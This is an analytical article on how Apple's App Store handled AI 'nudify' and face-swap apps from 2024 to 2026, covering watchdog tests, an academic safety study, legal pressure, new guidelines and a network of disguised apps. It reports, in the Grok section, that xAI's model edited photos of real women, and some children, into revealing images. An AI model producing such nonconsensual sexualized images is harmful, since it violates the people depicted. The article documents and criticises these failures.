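On April 22, 2024, the news site 404 Media reported on Instagram ads for apps that promised fake nude images of real people, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Battles AI Deepfake Apps But the War Looks Unwinnable* (2024). Some of the apps put a person's face on an adult picture, and others claimed to strip the clothes from an ordinary photo, AppleInsider reported. Apple removed three apps from its store, but only after 404 Media sent it links to the apps and their ads. 404 Media concluded that Apple couldn't find such apps itself, but the episode shows only that Apple hadn't found these three, even though they were advertised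 on Instagram.

Later that year a bipartisan group of members of Congress asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, what he was doing about the problem. In their letter, which 404 Media quotes, they blamed "loopholes" in Apple's guidelines. They were probably wrong, because guideline 1.1.4 already covered pornographic images and Apple had failed to notice that these apps made them.

Face-swap apps put one person's face on another person's body. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes some that look harmless on the App Store but run ads on other sites offering nude images. The article suggests that Apple should perhaps ban face-swap apps entirely. A ban would be easy to enforce, but it would remove apps that people use for jokes and costumes. Apple repeatedly declined to answer 404 Media's questions.

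### Apple's warning to xAI

In January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok to edit ordinary photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Three Democratic senators urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*.

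Apple kept X and Grok on the store and negotiated in private. Its account became public in April, when NBC News obtained its letter to the senators. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had contacted both teams after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage. Apple rejected xAI's first fix, then reviewed new versions of both apps. According to the passage quoted by MacTech (2026), it decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a later version.

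The threat seems to have had some effect. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone app for its April report, the app refused to undress women in uploaded photos. But Apple's leverage over xAI covered only its app, not the Grok model, and another developer's app still used the model to make a topless picture that spring.

Apple gave xAI a warning and a chance to fix Grok, as it did with other developers. So although Apple removed more than two dozen lesser-known apps that same month, it didn't necessarily spare Grok because Musk's company is powerful.

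### Two searches of the store

Those January removals followed the first of the Tech Transparency Project's tests. The group searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tried dozens of the top results, plus apps from a list provided by the broadcaster CNBC. It used AI-generated photos of women who don't exist and tested only free features. If an app had no free features, the group judged it by the templates on its home screen.

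The Tech Transparency Project counted 47 nudify apps on Apple's store and 55 on Google Play, with 38 on both. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps on its store, while the group counted 27 removals. Some of the 47 did not clearly violate Apple's rules, because they only put women in bikinis or other scanty clothing. That may be one reason Apple left some apps up, but it did not explain its decision on each app.

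For its April report, the group looked at how Apple's search helps people find these apps. On an iPhone with a new account, it ran seven searches and tested the first ten results of each, including ads. The searches returned 46 different apps, and 18 of them (39.1%) could show a woman nude or scantily clad. On Google Play, 20 of 49 apps could. Apple's autocomplete suggestions then led the testers to nine such apps.

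Three of the seven searches on Apple's store showed an ad for such an app first, which means Apple had sold the top position to the developer despite its policy against ads that promote "adult-oriented themes". This finding is the hardest to excuse because Apple runs the ad system itself, and that system was matching these apps to searches for sexual or deepfake tools, whereas a reviewer can miss a feature buried in a photo editor. After the group and Bloomberg News sent Apple their findings, Apple removed 15 apps.

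The 39.1% applies only to the top results for words that someone might type when looking for an app that can undress people. Nobody has tested a random sample of the store, so the share of all its AI image apps that can do this is unknown.

According to the analytics firm AppMagic, the apps in the April report had 483 million downloads and over $122 million in lifetime revenue. Those totals cover both stores and every use of the apps, so they would include a payment for a cartoon portrait.

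In October the group published a third report, on 135 apps with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The apps average about 41 million downloads each, so a few very popular general-purpose apps probably account for most of the total. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so Apple and Google's combined share of the revenue would be at most about $1.2 billion, not the full $3.9 billion that Sherman (2026) says they made in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. How much of that money came from fake nudes is unknown.

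### What the developers said

Many developers never answered the Tech Transparency Project, and some of its emails bounced. Most replies came from companies that said they were surprised. An Istanbul developer whose app had appeared in one of Apple's ads said it was "not previously aware of this specific scenario" and had added safeguards. A Polish developer conceded that "the app should not behave in this way" and updated his Android app the same day, but needed more time for the iPhone version. A San Francisco company called its app's result a "potential edge case or enforcement gap".

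Others disputed the test. One company, whose companion app the group had tested on Google Play, replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition".

These developers have a strong incentive to claim ignorance, but some of them did change their products. When the group retested three Android apps that had produced nudity in January, all three blocked nudity but still made bikini pictures. A complaint can therefore be useful even if it doesn't lead to removal. In the October test, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores kept working on phones that already had them, a limit that a fix on the developer's server may not have.

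### Most face-swap apps had no filter

For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (2026), Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, searched both stores and found 420 face-swap apps. They excluded 265, mostly because the apps were broken, were no longer available or didn't let users combine two pictures of their own. They tested the other 155 with four pairs of AI-generated images, each pair showing a clothed person and a nude body. The pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin.

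An app was "unsafe" if it completed all four swaps, "partially safe" if it completed some, and "safe" if it refused them all.

| Result | Apple | Android | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Partially safe | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Safe | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |
| Tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

This sample also came from a search, but the search was for an ordinary product, so the result is more worrying than the 39.1%. Even if every app the researchers excluded was harmless, about a third of the 210 apps they found on Apple's store would still be unsafe.

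None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nude images, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed all of them. Running the same four swaps would have caught 68 of the 85 Apple apps on the first attempt. The reviewer would sometimes have had to pay, since 61 of the 109 unsafe apps charged for face swaps. The Tech Transparency Project used only free features, so it may have missed some apps.

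The difference between the stores is statistically significant (p = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rules may explain it, because Google explicitly required generative AI apps to block forbidden content and Apple didn't. That's plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of a written rule from differences in enforcement or in the developers each store attracts. Repeating the test now that Apple has changed its rules would help isolate the effect of the rule.

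Zeng told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that the underlying models weren't designed to prevent this use and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. The study points to some easy precautions for developers. They should check the uploaded pictures as well as the result, and test the filter on people with different skin tones, because half of the partially safe apps failed only on images of dark-skinned people. A warning isn't enough, since some apps told users not to upload explicit pictures and then completed the swap anyway.

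### San Francisco's demand

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple purges AI 'nudify' apps from App Store* (2026). His office had identified eight nudify apps on Apple's store and five on Google Play. PCWPlus' *Az Apple végre törli a vetkőztető appokat*, a Hungarian article based on WIRED's coverage, reports that the office argued the companies were making money from the apps through commissions as well as hosting them.

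Apple removed several apps and said it had always banned such apps. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) links the removals to the legal pressure. Eight apps is far fewer than the 47 in January, but a city attorney's letter carries a legal threat that a watchdog's report does not. The commission argument is also harder for Apple to answer than a complaint about a missed app, because Apple profits from each sale until it acts.

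### The October 2026 rules

Apple revised its guidelines on October 16, 2026, as Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, reported. Two of the changes matter most here:

- **Guideline 1.2**, on user-generated content, now addresses "nonconsensual intimate imagery" by name. Developers have to actively prevent it and remove it.
- **Guideline 2.5.19** is the new rule against bait-and-switch.

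Apple said in its announcement, which Tsai quotes, that it had "long" prohibited pornographic material, including apps that create sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. It also said that hidden features were already against the rules. Tsai finds it telling that Apple responded to violations of existing rules by strengthening those rules.

A developer who lied to App Review under guideline 2.3.1 will also lie under 2.5.19. But the change to guideline 1.2 helps the developers who said they were surprised. It leaves little doubt that they must filter private pictures as well as public posts, because Apple now bans apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026).

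It is less clear whether a fake bikini picture counts as "intimate". Apple's announcement uses the phrase "sexually explicit images", which suggests that such a picture doesn't count, but a cautious developer would block these edits to photos of real people too. Asking users to confirm that the person in the photo agreed to the edit would not help much, because the app can't check the answer.

The group points out that Apple announced the changes three days after being asked to comment on the October report. The timing suggests that the report may have prompted the changes, though Apple may have been working on them since San Francisco's letter in July.

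For that report, the group set up two Apple and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one of each. It ran 14 searches and tested the first 15 results. By then Apple was blocking five of the search terms, including "nudify", but the group says both companies still showed the accounts ads for nudify apps. The Apple account with parental controls could download 24 such apps, according to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Guardian's coverage. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that, as before, the tally included bikini and lingerie images.

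Apple replied that the testers had used older software without its latest parental controls, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). That may be a fair objection to the findings about parental controls, but it doesn't explain why the apps were on the store. More persuasively, Apple said it had removed 28 of the listed apps before it received the report. The group saw 25 of them disappear during its research. These removals are the best public evidence that Apple now finds some nudify apps without being given a list, which 404 Media had doubted in 2024.

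### Can App Review stop bait-and-switch?

On November 2, 2026, WIRED described a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains. The operators marketed the apps as everyday services, such as language lessons or workout coaching, but some users were shown a tool for generating explicit images, including scenes of sexual violence. The operators had been publishing the apps for about a year, at times dozens a week, and advertised them on Meta's platforms. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

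Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). The network's more than 400 apps and domains include websites and Android apps, so the rest were not all apps that Apple could have removed. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) reports that Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025, but WIRED still found ads leading to the apps.

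Tsai is mostly right that App Review can't prevent bait-and-switch when features are hidden this well, and more reviewers would change little. But many of the apps that outsiders found in 2026 didn't hide these features. They had undressing templates on their home screens or failed a researcher's first face-swap test. Apple could catch many of those apps before listing them, and the bait-and-switch argument doesn't excuse missing them.

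Apple can also keep checking apps after they are on the store. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, investigated the network by taking apart the code of its apps and websites. Apple has every version that developers submit, their account details and its own software for comparing apps, so it should be better placed than Bouchaud to notice that dozens of new apps a week are related. It could also follow ads from other platforms to its own store, as 404 Media did in 2024. These checks wouldn't catch every app, since operators can change their code and open new accounts, but they would make it harder for a network like this one to run for a year.

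On November 18 the three senators who had written about Grok questioned Apple and Google about their ability to "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval", according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). They want answers by December 9.
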